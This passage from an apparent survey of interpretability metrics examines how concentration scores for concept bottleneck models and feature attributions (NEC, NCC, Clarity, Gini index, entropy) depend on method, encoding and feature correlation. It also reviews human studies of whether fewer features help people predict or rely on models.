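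NEC depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image. When there are few classes, it also limits how many concepts the whole model can use. With three classes, for instance, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that some classes need more variety. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, which call for different concepts even if each photograph needs only a few.

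Their replacement, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), uses a score from the second section, the smallest number of concepts that cover a chosen share τ of the total absolute contribution. NCC averages this number over all images and classes. De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95.

In the goldfinch example, three concepts cover 94% of the total and four cover 98%, so the count at τ = 0.95 is 4. In another photograph, the yellow body might contribute 4.8 out of a total of 5.0, or 96%, so the count would be 1. NEC counts five concepts for the class in both cases.

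At τ = 1, NCC equals NEC, because NCC then counts every concept with a non-zero contribution. A contribution is zero only if the weight or the concept score is zero, and concept scores are almost never exactly zero because they vary continuously. The count for a class is therefore its number of non-zero weights, whatever the image, and averaging over classes gives NEC.

De Santis and colleagues trained their own system, M-CBM, to a value of 5 on each measure. It uses a network called a sparse autoencoder to break an existing classifier's internal signals into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then names these patterns, which serve as M-CBM's concepts. ISIC2018 contains images of seven types of skin lesion.

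| | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Concepts available | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Concepts in use at NEC 5 | 253 | 29 | 2,343 |
| Concepts in use at NCC 5 | 271 | 47 | 2,572 |
| Accuracy at NEC 5 | 72.5% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy at NCC 5 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy of the original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The choice of measure matters most on ISIC2018, where a model with seven classes and an NEC of 5 can use at most 35 concepts. Switching to NCC lets the model use 18 more concepts and raises accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with about one point on the other datasets. The ISIC2018 gain falls to 1.2 points if every lesion type counts equally.

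Covering 95% of the contributions never takes more concepts than covering all of them, so a model's NCC is never higher than its NEC. A limit of 5 on NCC is therefore less strict than the same limit on NEC, and the higher accuracies don't show that NCC is the better measure. The argument for NCC is that it counts the concepts that matter in each decision, which is closer to what a reader of the explanation has to check.

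This score has two weaknesses. It averages over all classes, so on ImageNet 999 of every 1,000 counts describe classes that the model rejected. De Santis and colleagues mention that one can instead count concepts for the predicted class only, which seems more relevant to users. Also, the concepts that cover 95% of the contributions don't always determine the prediction, because when two classes have almost the same total, the remaining 5% can change which one is predicted.

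### Leakage through a single concept

A random concept layer leaks information through many weak concepts, so limiting the number of concepts reduces this leakage. But a single concept can also leak information, as De Santis and colleagues found in VLG-CBM, which had looked very good when evaluated with NEC.

VLG-CBM gets its training labels from an object detector. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and the detector looks for them only in images of that class. Images of other classes count as lacking them. A concept proposed for only one class is therefore positive only in images of that class, so learning to detect it is nearly the same as learning to recognize the class.

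To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced all the concept names for CUB with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and ran the original procedure. The model nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5. Each decision rests on one or two concepts, which is an excellent result by any concentration score, even though the explanations are meaningless.

They then ran the detector for every concept on every image. Accuracy dropped considerably for both real and random names, and it fell further as the NCC decreased. Real names gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones at a low NCC. With M-CBM, real concepts were clearly more accurate than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards.

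In the 2024 experiment, VLG-CBM's accuracy stayed steady at low NECs, which Srivastava and colleagues took as a sign that its concepts carried real meaning. However, class labels disguised as concepts would produce the same steady accuracy. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that NCC doesn't eliminate leakage either, because models with random words still do far better than chance.

### Clarity

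Neither NEC nor NCC depends on whether the concepts are actually in the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, add this check to a composite score with three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Sparsity is the fraction of all available concepts that are inactive for an image.
- Precision is the fraction of active concepts that human annotators marked as present in the image. It counts as 0 if no concept is active.
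- Accuracy is the fraction of images the model classifies correctly using only the active concepts.

Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy).

Clarity is a harmonic mean, which stays close to its smallest part, so a model can't make up for wrong concepts with high accuracy. Suppose two models each activate 12 of the 312 concepts that annotators recorded for CUB, which gives both a sparsity of 0.96. In the first, 6 of the 12 are correct and accuracy is 0.75, so Clarity is 3/(1.04 + 2 + 1.33) = 0.69. In the second, only 2 are correct but accuracy is 0.85, so Clarity is 3/(1.04 + 6 + 1.18) = 0.37. The ordinary averages of the same three scores are much closer, at 0.74 and 0.66.

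The same example shows that Clarity hardly depends on how many concepts a model activates. If the first model activated 24 concepts and half of them were still correct, a reader would have twice as many concepts to check, but Clarity would fall only from 0.686 to 0.679. Losing one percentage point of precision has about the same effect. Sparsity is a fraction of the whole vocabulary, so adding concepts that the model never uses raises it, as it does the Gini index.

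Panousis and Marcos compared models that score concepts using a predictor trained on the human annotations with models that use CLIP's estimate of how well an image matches a concept's name. They combined each type with three methods of switching concepts off for individual images. The ℓ1 method penalizes the total size of the switches, the ℓ0 method approximates a penalty on the number of active concepts, and the Bernoulli method starts from the assumption that each concept has a very small chance of being active. The table shows the results for CUB with the larger of two backbones.

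| Source of concept scores | Method | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
| Trained predictor | ℓ1 | 77.3% | 0.941 | 0.474 | 0.67 |
| Trained predictor | ℓ0 | 80.0% | 0.843 | 0.339 | 0.56 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | ℓ1 | 68.8% | 0.974 | 0.175 | 0.37 |
| CLIP | ℓ0 | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |

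The most accurate model has the lowest Clarity, and the most concentrated model has the second lowest. The trained predictor also led on SUN, a dataset of scenes with 102 annotated concepts. This is unsurprising because the predictor was trained on the same kind of annotations that determine precision, while CLIP was not.

Three published systems did badly on CUB with the human-annotated concepts. Post-Hoc CBM had a Clarity of 0.25, Label-Free CBM (LF-CBM) 0.35 and Sparse-CBM 0.21. Only about 10% of the annotated concepts are present in a typical CUB image, so choosing concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.10. Post-Hoc CBM and Sparse-CBM did little or no better, with precisions of 0.11 and 0.10. Panousis and Marcos point out, however, that some of these systems were designed for much larger vocabularies.

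### What precision adds

The clearest case for precision comes from a test in which Panousis and Marcos kept only the four highest-scoring concepts for each image.

| Source of concept scores | Active concepts | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 4 | 22.6% | 0.80 |
| CLIP | 4 | 21.7% | 0.22 |

These models have almost the same accuracy, and counting active concepts doesn't distinguish them. But a user would see about three correct concepts out of four with the first model and about one out of four with the second.

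A more common check is the fraction of all concepts that a model correctly marks as present or absent. It is much less informative because about 90% of concepts are absent from a typical image, so a model that marked everything absent would score about 90%. In the larger table, the models with the best and worst Clarity scored 90% and 79%, and the CLIP model with the ℓ1 method scored 88% despite a precision of only 0.175.

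Precision counts all active concepts equally, so a wrong concept that accounts for 90% of a decision lowers the score no more than one that accounts for 1%. It also requires annotations for every image, and these can be wrong. De Santis and colleagues note that a single non-expert labelled each CUB attribute and that some distinctions, such as between a red and a rufous belly, are subjective. Precision also counts a concept as correct if it is present in the image, even if it isn't a good reason for the decision.

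### The human study

Panousis and Marcos also tested whether Clarity matches people's trust. They recruited 50 people online and showed each person 30 bird images. Each image appeared with a model's active concepts and their contributions, with supporting concepts in green and opposing ones in red. Participants judged from the concepts whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). A model's trust score was its mean rating.

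The eight models' trust scores correlated with the following measures.

| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean of the three parts | 0.97 |
| Precision alone | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three parts | 0.91 |
| Sparsity alone | 0.63 |
| Accuracy alone | −0.47 |

The correlations for sparsity and accuracy were not statistically significant. Models with a trained predictor had a mean trust score of 0.79. Those based on CLIP had a mean of −0.03, which means people on average couldn't tell whether these models were right.

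The study is good evidence that people notice when the listed concepts don't fit the bird, but weak evidence for the Clarity formula in particular. It covered only eight models, which fall into a high-precision group and a low-precision group, so the difference between correlations of 0.97 and 0.94 could easily be chance. Leaving sparsity out of the formula also gave a correlation of 0.97, so including the number of concepts didn't improve the fit.

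A useful explanation would lead people to trust correct predictions and doubt wrong ones, but a mean trust rating can't show whether they did. If anything, participants gave lower ratings to the more accurate models.

### Over-reliance on one concept

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, found that a penalty on the final weights, which pushes a model to use fewer concepts, led their classifier to rely too heavily on a single one. They don't report how many decisions this affected. This is a problem because a bird classifier that depends on "yellow body" alone will fail when a branch hides the body.

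Their remedy was concept dropout, which switched off each concept at random with a probability of 20% during training, so the classifier couldn't depend on any one of them and had to spread its decisions more widely. In their experiments, some dropout improved accuracy, but too much reduced it. On ImageNet, the classifier also used more concepts as dropout increased, so a concentration score would rate the repaired model as worse than the faulty one.

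Schrodi and colleagues identified a second problem with counting concepts per class. A model can use few concepts for each class and still use nearly all of them overall. On ImageNet, LF-CBM used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts. They added a gate that sets a concept to zero for an image unless the concept's score exceeds a learned threshold. With the gate and dropout, their model used an average of 21 of 3,000 concepts per image and had an accuracy of 79.0%, compared with 79.6% without either.

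### Accuracy against a concept budget

Another approach limits the size of the whole concept vocabulary and measures how accuracy grows as concepts are added. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a model one concept at a time, using an ordinary classifier as a teacher. In each round, they find the inputs on which the concept model differs most from the teacher and add the concept that best accounts for the difference. Candidate concepts come from parts of the input that influence the teacher's output but not yet the concept model's.

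Stammer and colleagues then train the final layer with nested dropout, which hides all concepts after a randomly chosen position in the list. The trained model can therefore predict from only the first 5, 20 or 100 concepts without retraining. They use the curve of accuracy against the number of concepts to find how many the model needs to reach 90%, 95% and 98% of its accuracy with all concepts.

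| Dataset | Classes | Concepts selected | Accuracy compared with teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (everyday categories) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

At most 27 concepts were enough to reach 90% of full accuracy on Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, and reaching 98% took only a few more. Classifying skin lesions took 135 concepts for 90% and more than twice as many for 98%, even though that dataset has the fewest classes. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to a difficult task with unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. No single budget, such as five concepts per class, seems to suit every task.

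These percentages are relative to the model's own best result, so a poor model can reach 98% with very few concepts. When classifying sentences from medical abstracts, the model needed only 23 concepts with a weak teacher but was right 44% of the time. With a better teacher, it used 100 concepts and was right 76% of the time. A budget curve should also show absolute accuracy.

The budget can also vary between inputs. The model adds concepts in order and stops when it is confident enough. In the paper's examples, the model needed two concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog to pass 90% confidence, and 14 for a polar bear to reach 95%. This saves the reader effort on easy cases, but the model may stop early because it is confidently wrong.

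Stammer and colleagues warn that a compact set of concepts does not prove the teacher is sound. The procedure selects concepts that reduce disagreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the concept model will probably reproduce it. But a person can at least check a few dozen concepts for such shortcuts.

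## Does the score describe the classifier or the explanation method?

Most classifiers have no layer of named concepts, so their concentration scores depend on the attribution method and its settings as well as on the classifier. The scores also depend on how the developer divides the input into features.

### One classifier, many scores

LIME is the simplest example, because its user sets the word limit K. With K = 6 and a document of 200 different words, the effective number of features can't exceed 6 and the Gini index can't fall below 1 − 6/200 = 0.97. These limits hold for every classifier, including one that gives all 200 words equal weight.

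A newer method for images has a similar control. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, present ERIG, which moves from a baseline to the input as Integrated Gradients does. At each step, it divides the change in the network's output among the pixels. Pixel i receives the fraction

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i and τ is a "temperature" that the user sets. Suppose an image has two pixels with squared gradients of 2 and 1. At τ = 0.25, the first pixel gets 98% of the credit and the effective number is 1.04. At τ = 3, it gets 58% and the effective number is 1.95. The network is the same in both cases. Myana and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on 3, where their tests of faithfulness and object location gave results close to the best.

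Methods without such an obvious control also differ. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) trained one network on each of three datasets to recognize types of land in satellite and aerial images, then applied five methods to the networks. Occlusion covers part of the image and records the drop in the network's confidence. DeepLIFT and LRP pass the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. The table gives the average Gini index over 1,024 test images.

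| Method | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| LRP | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Switching explanation methods on the same network changes the index by 0.20 to 0.40, while switching both the network and the images under the same method changes it by at most 0.19. A difference between one classifier's DeepLIFT score and another's Occlusion score would therefore mostly reflect the methods.

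The settings explain part of the gap. Occlusion averaged the results of overlapping square windows 50 pixels wide, on images that were only 120 pixels wide in two of the datasets. This procedure gives neighbouring pixels similar attributions, so it can't produce a small area of high attribution. LIME divided each image into 15 regions. With regions of equal size, the Gini index would be only about 0.93 even if one region received all the attribution.

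The ranking of explanation methods also depends on the concentration score. DeepLIFT was the most concentrated method on all three datasets by the Gini index, but entropy ranked a different method first on each dataset. On BigEarthNet, Occlusion was the least concentrated of the five methods by Gini and the most concentrated by entropy.

### Concentrated maps that miss the object

Myana and colleagues compared six methods on six networks trained on ImageNet. Besides ERIG and Integrated Gradients, they tested IDGI, which weights pixels by their squared gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the image. The other two, Blur IG and Guided IG, change the path from baseline to input.

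To test whether a method locates the object, they scaled its attributions from 0 to 1 and kept the pixels above a threshold. They then calculated the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the kept pixels and the object's outline divided by the total area the two cover, and averaged it over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. The insertion score in the table tests faithfulness by revealing pixels in order of attribution and measuring how quickly the network's confidence rises. The results are for one of the networks, ViT-Base, and the entropy is rescaled so that 1 means an even spread.

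| Method | Gini index | Rescaled entropy | IoU | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.930 | 0.921 | 0.007 | 0.692 |
| ERIG | 0.841 | 0.823 | 0.120 | 0.693 |
| Guided IG | 0.819 | 0.998 | 0.037 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.700 | 0.998 | 0.054 | 0.535 |
| Blur IG | 0.697 | 0.998 | 0.066 | 0.569 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.648 | 0.998 | 0.115 | 0.367 |

IDGI was the most concentrated method by the Gini index on five of the six networks, yet it had the lowest IoU on all six. By entropy, ERIG was the most concentrated on every network. Myana and colleagues explain that IDGI gives very large attributions to a few scattered pixels, which raises the Gini index. ERIG lacks these peaks but has a quieter background, which lowers the entropy.

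This explanation is incomplete, because the two scores come from different renderings of each map. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a common size, shares with a Gini index of 0.93 can't have a rescaled entropy above about 0.78. IDGI reports a rescaled entropy of 0.92 alongside that Gini index, so the two scores can't describe the same shares, and some of the disagreement must come from the image processing.

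The low IoU also doesn't prove that IDGI chose the wrong pixels. If an object covers 10,000 pixels and a method highlights 100 of them, the IoU is 0.01 even though every highlighted pixel is on the object. On the insertion test, IDGI scored almost the same as ERIG. SmoothGrad had the second-best IoU but the worst insertion score, so it would be a better choice than IDGI for outlining the object but a worse one for finding out what the network relies on.

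Myana and colleagues point out that shuffling all of a map's pixels into random speckle would not change its Gini index or entropy.

### Classes that fill the image

Concentration scores also depend on the size of the object the classifier recognizes. If a method spreads credit evenly over the object, the explanation for a forest that fills 90% of an aerial photograph has a Gini index of 0.10, and the explanation for a pond that fills 5% has a Gini index of 0.95, although both mark exactly the right area.

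Klotz and colleagues show this with a photograph from DeepGlobe that is almost entirely forest. Occlusion highlighted the whole forest, and its map had a Gini index of 0.08. LRP highlighted a small patch, and its map had an index of 0.47. They describe the LRP map as compact but misleading, and conclude that complexity metrics can underrate good explanations of classes that cover large areas.

Their example doesn't show which map describes the network better. A network may recognize a forest from one patch of trees, and Klotz and colleagues note that a small region can be enough to identify a class. Across DeepGlobe, Occlusion did slightly better than LRP on both tests of faithfulness (0.75 against 0.69, and 0.68 against 0.66). This supports their reading, but only weakly.

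An earlier and larger benchmark had already given reason to doubt these metrics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) ranked 17 attribution methods by 20 metrics on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. On two-dimensional images, the Gini index, entropy and effective complexity ranked the methods in nearly the same order. All three ranked LRP first, but LRP came between 11th and 16th on ten of the eleven faithfulness metrics. All three ranked Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients, last, even though it was among the best methods for faithfulness and stability.

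Klein and colleagues were suspicious of this close agreement. The metrics also rated Grad-CAM as complex, even though its maps looked to them more localized and less noisy than most. They suggest this is because the metrics treat every pixel as a separate feature, which favours methods that pick out the fewest pixels. A person can easily take in a single solid region, even if it contains thousands of pixels.

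### Copied features and the choice of units

The problem with pixels is an example of a more general one, which can be shown with a two-feature model. Suppose the features' shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the effective number based on squared shares is 1/(0.36 + 0.16) = 1.92. If a developer adds an exact copy of the first feature and retraining splits its weight equally between the two copies, the shares become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The effective number rises to 2.94, even though every prediction stays the same.

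| Version of the model | Shares | Effective number | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| Copy added, weight split | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 2.94 | 0.07 |
| Copy added but not used | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 1.92 | 0.40 |

The last two models make the same predictions from the same data, but the first looks less concentrated than the original on both scores, and the second looks much more concentrated by the Gini index. The Cloning property from the second section doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the developer copies the whole list.

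SHAP can give two different results even for the model that ignores the copy. One version of SHAP replaces missing features with values drawn independently of the known ones, and gives the unused copy a score of zero. Another version estimates missing features from the known ones. Since either copy can be inferred from the other, this version gives each of them 0.3, and the effective number is 2.94 again.

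For images, the developer has to choose whether to count pixels or regions as features. Suppose a photograph has a bird covering 100 pixels and sky covering 900, and each gets half the credit, spread evenly over its pixels. The effective number is 2 and the Gini index is 0 if the developer counts regions, but they are 360 and 0.40 if the developer counts pixels. Doubling the image's width and height would raise the effective number of pixels to 1,440 without adding anything for a person to check.

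Categories stored as several yes/no columns cause the same problem, as in the income dataset from the third section. In the data used by *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), twelve features turn into 106 such columns, and occupation would get 15 attributions. If occupation had a share of 0.6, spread evenly over its 15 columns, the effective number in the two-feature example would be 5.4 instead of 1.92. LIME also changes these columns independently, so it tests the classifier on people with two occupations or none.

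The usual remedy is to report one attribution per original feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) does this by adding up the attributions of the columns that encode each feature. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) instead treats the encoding as part of the model, so SHAP varies only the original features. The two results can differ because, when SHAP handles the columns separately, it may reveal other features in between two columns of the same feature. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), recovering the original feature's attribution from its columns requires a method like the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that keeps each group of features together.

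### Correlated features

Features are rarely exact copies of each other, but they often carry much of the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio. If the developer retrains the model 20 times, SHAP may rank income as the most important feature in about half of the models and debt-to-income ratio in the rest.

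They prove that no ranking of such features can have all of the following properties:

- It is faithful, so a feature with a larger attribution in a model ranks higher for that model.
- It is stable, so the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete, so it puts every pair of features in order.

The proof assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. Suppose the two features are income and debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above debt ratio, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But some model relies more on debt ratio, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

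Their results on how unequally each type of model divides the credit are more useful for scoring concentration. Boosted trees are trained in sequence, so if an early tree uses income, later trees can gain from the debt ratio only the information that income didn't provide. That is a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original when the two features have correlation ρ. Income's attribution is therefore predicted to be 1/(1 − ρ²) times the debt ratio's. This assumes, among other things, that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it.

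The table gives predicted and measured ratios at a correlation of 0.9. The last column converts each ratio into an effective number for a decision that depends only on two such features.

| Model | Larger attribution ÷ smaller | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso (a linear model that drops features), predicted | Infinite | 1.00 |
| Boosted trees, predicted | 5.26 | 1.37 |
| Boosted trees with one split each, measured | 1.99 | 1.80 |
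| Boosted trees with up to three levels, measured | 1.30 | 1.97 |
| Random forest with many trees, predicted | Close to 1 | 2.00 |

The prediction for boosted trees is much too high for real ones, and Caraker and colleagues present their formulas as rough guides. The result for Lasso is also idealized, since Lasso can keep two correlated features if each adds enough information. Still, the type of model can change how concentrated a decision looks even when the data contain the same information.

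The score can also stay the same while the explanation changes. Suppose each retrained model gives 84% of the credit to one feature and 16% to the other, but the leading feature varies from model to model. Every model has an effective number of 1.37, so the score looks perfectly reliable, even though the reason an applicant is given for being refused depends on chance.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets, and think the true figure is probably higher because their survey would have missed many cases. They propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models. In simulations, this reduced the share of comparisons in which two correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%. In the example above, averaging would bring both shares close to 50% and the effective number close to 2. That effective number describes what the training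 procedure tends to produce, but the bank uses only one of the models, and that model does rely mainly on one feature.

### Models that agree on the answer but not on the reasons

Different types of model can have different attributions even when they make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* tests this on 24 datasets with four types of tree-based model and one linear model, logistic regression. It includes only the cases for which all five models made the same prediction, on average 68% of the test data. Each of the 93,510 comparisons is the Spearman correlation between two models' SHAP attributions for the same case.

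The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed.

In a second experiment, XGBoost and logistic regression were trained on the same data, and 61.9% of their comparisons fell below 0.5. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. The paper takes this as proof that randomness in training has no effect, but XGBoost does no random sampling by default, so the two models were probably identical. Using different versions of SHAP for the tree-based models and logistic regression also weakens the comparison between model types.

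The paper also proves that the gap between trees and linear models doesn't disappear with more data when the true relationship includes an interaction between features. A linear model can't represent the interaction and has to spread it over individual features. The size of the gap also depends on the attribution method. It was 0.08 with LIME on five of the datasets and 0.26 with SHAP on all 24.

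In one example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, XGBoost and logistic regression both classified the same defendant as high-risk. The five largest shares were 0.38, 0.24, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.09 for XGBoost, and 0.42, 0.29, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.05 for logistic regression. The effective numbers are similar, at 3.9 and 3.4, even though the main reason was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

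Both explanations may describe their classifiers correctly. They just don't show that the case itself has only a few relevant features.

### Explanations that change while predictions don't

An explanation can also change while the classifier and its answer stay the same. Myana and colleagues searched for small changes to images that would alter the attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted class. For Integrated Gradients on one network, these changes shifted the attributions about three times as far as the largest shift they found with random noise. Someone who controls the input could therefore make a decision appear to rest on different features.

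They didn't measure whether concentration changed. It could stay the same even if the credit moved to other pixels, so a steady score doesn't show that the explanation is steady.

Stable attributions aren't necessarily informative either. Klotz and colleagues included a baseline of random numbers unrelated to the network. On one of their two stability tests, the baseline scored better than all five real methods on two of the three datasets.

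### Making comparisons fairer

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by comparing classifiers under the same conditions. They can use one attribution method with the same baseline and settings, decide in advance which columns, words or pixels count as one feature, and check that the explanations are faithful before scoring them. Klein and colleagues provide some support for this approach, since their rankings of methods changed little between datasets and network designs when the input type stayed the same.

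There were exceptions, such as LRP, whose ranking differed considerably between convolutional networks and transformers, a newer network design. LRP needs different rules for each type of network, so using "the same method" on both may not treat them equally.

The 15 occupation columns are easy to group, but there is no natural cutoff for when to group correlated features. Income and the debt ratio, for example, might have a correlation of 0.8. Grouping them hides which one the bank's model uses, but if they are kept separate, chance in training can affect the score. A researcher can report both results, but the data don't determine which is right.

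Checks of faithfulness can also be inconclusive. In the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, Occlusion ranked second of 17 methods on one faithfulness metric and sixteenth on another. Many of these metrics involve removing important pixels, on the assumption that the network's confidence will fall. But when Klotz and colleagues blacked out part of a field in an aerial photograph, the network's confidence that the image showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The rest of the field was still visible, and the black rectangle itself may have affected the prediction.

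For most real classifiers, nobody knows the correct attributions, so researchers can't pick the method that gives the right concentration. They can repeat the comparison with several methods and groupings. If the same classifier scores as more concentrated every time, the difference is less likely to come from a particular method. If the order changes, the scores don't show which classifier relies on fewer features.

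## Do people judge models better when fewer features matter?

Even a correct explanation is only useful if people can do something with it. The usual argument for concentration is that a person can follow a decision based on three features but not one based on three hundred. Experiments can test this, but the answer depends on what people have to do. For a bank employee working with a loan model, there are at least four outcomes to measure:

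- Prediction: the employee can tell what the model will decide about a new applicant. Researchers call this simulatability.
- Error detection: the employee notices when the model is wrong.
- Appropriate reliance: the employee follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.
- Stated trust: the employee says that the model can be trusted.

Being able to predict a model's decisions doesn't guarantee knowing when to rely on them. An employee who knows that the model refuses everyone with two missed payments can predict those refusals without knowing whether the rule is good. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also treats prediction and selective reliance as different kinds of usefulness that need separate tests.

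### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran the most direct test, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model predicted a price instead of a category, but it added up weighted features like the loan model does.

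The researchers varied whether the model used two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw the model's weights or only its predictions. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two models gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

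The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The second experiment repeated this with 750 people and prices one tenth as high. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there was a model, then revised their estimates.

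| Outcome | Groups compared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Two visible weights against the other groups | Better | Better | Not tested |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Two visible weights against eight hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Correcting a price that was far too high | Visible weights against hidden | Worse | Worse | No significant difference |
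| Stated confidence in the model | Two visible weights against eight hidden | Higher by 0.25 on a five-point scale | No significant difference | Not tested |

Using fewer features clearly helped people predict the model's output when they could see its weights. The group that saw eight weights did worst, even worse than the groups that saw none. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two weights also gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions before seeing those predictions, probably because they had learned the weights.

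Better prediction didn't lead to better reliance. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done better on average by copying it. Yet people with two visible weights stayed no closer to its predictions than people with eight hidden ones. The third experiment also measured the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

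Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly either.

These comparisons change the number of features and their visibility together, so they don't isolate the effect of having fewer features. In an unplanned analysis, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the group shown eight weights deviated most from the model's predictions in the first two experiments. Showing many weights may therefore discourage people from following a good model. But people shown only two weights didn't follow the model more closely than people shown a black box. The first experiment could reliably detect a difference of $50,000, so it may have missed a smaller one.

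### Visible weights and missed mistakes

To test whether people catch a model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The number of features had no strong effect on how much people corrected it.

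The researchers suggest two reasons. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout. People who could predict the model well had just written down its inflated price, which may have pulled their own estimate up. If so, predicting a model well can make its errors harder to correct. In the third experiment, where people saw their own earlier estimate instead, the difference disappeared.

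The fourth experiment tested the first reason with 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but with the warning the two groups did not differ significantly. This fits the idea that the weights were distracting, but the warning would also help people who had overlooked the bathrooms for some other reason.

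All participants were laypeople working with one kind of model. Those given the two-feature model could also see six facts that it did not use, which may have made it seem crude.

### Choosing the more accurate model

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave 796 people a related task: choosing which of two models they expected to predict the price of Airbnb listings more accurately. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the first was more accurate. Before choosing, participants saw an explanation of each model that listed between 1 and 19 features.

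The number of features had no detectable effect on people's choices, but this is weak evidence that it makes no difference. People chose correctly only 51% to 62% of the time with real explanations, and 55% of the time with random numbers presented as explanations. Because hardly anyone could do the task, the number of features had little chance to matter. The estimated effect was also imprecise, at 0.02 with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the change in log-odds for each extra feature, going from 1 feature to 19 could move a person's accuracy from 50% to anywhere between 37% and 75%.

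In the newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people did much better with explanations that listed at most six words. A word such as "Posting" was obviously a bad reason to classify a text as atheist. A list of housing features gives no such clue about which city the model learned from.

### Longer rules take more time

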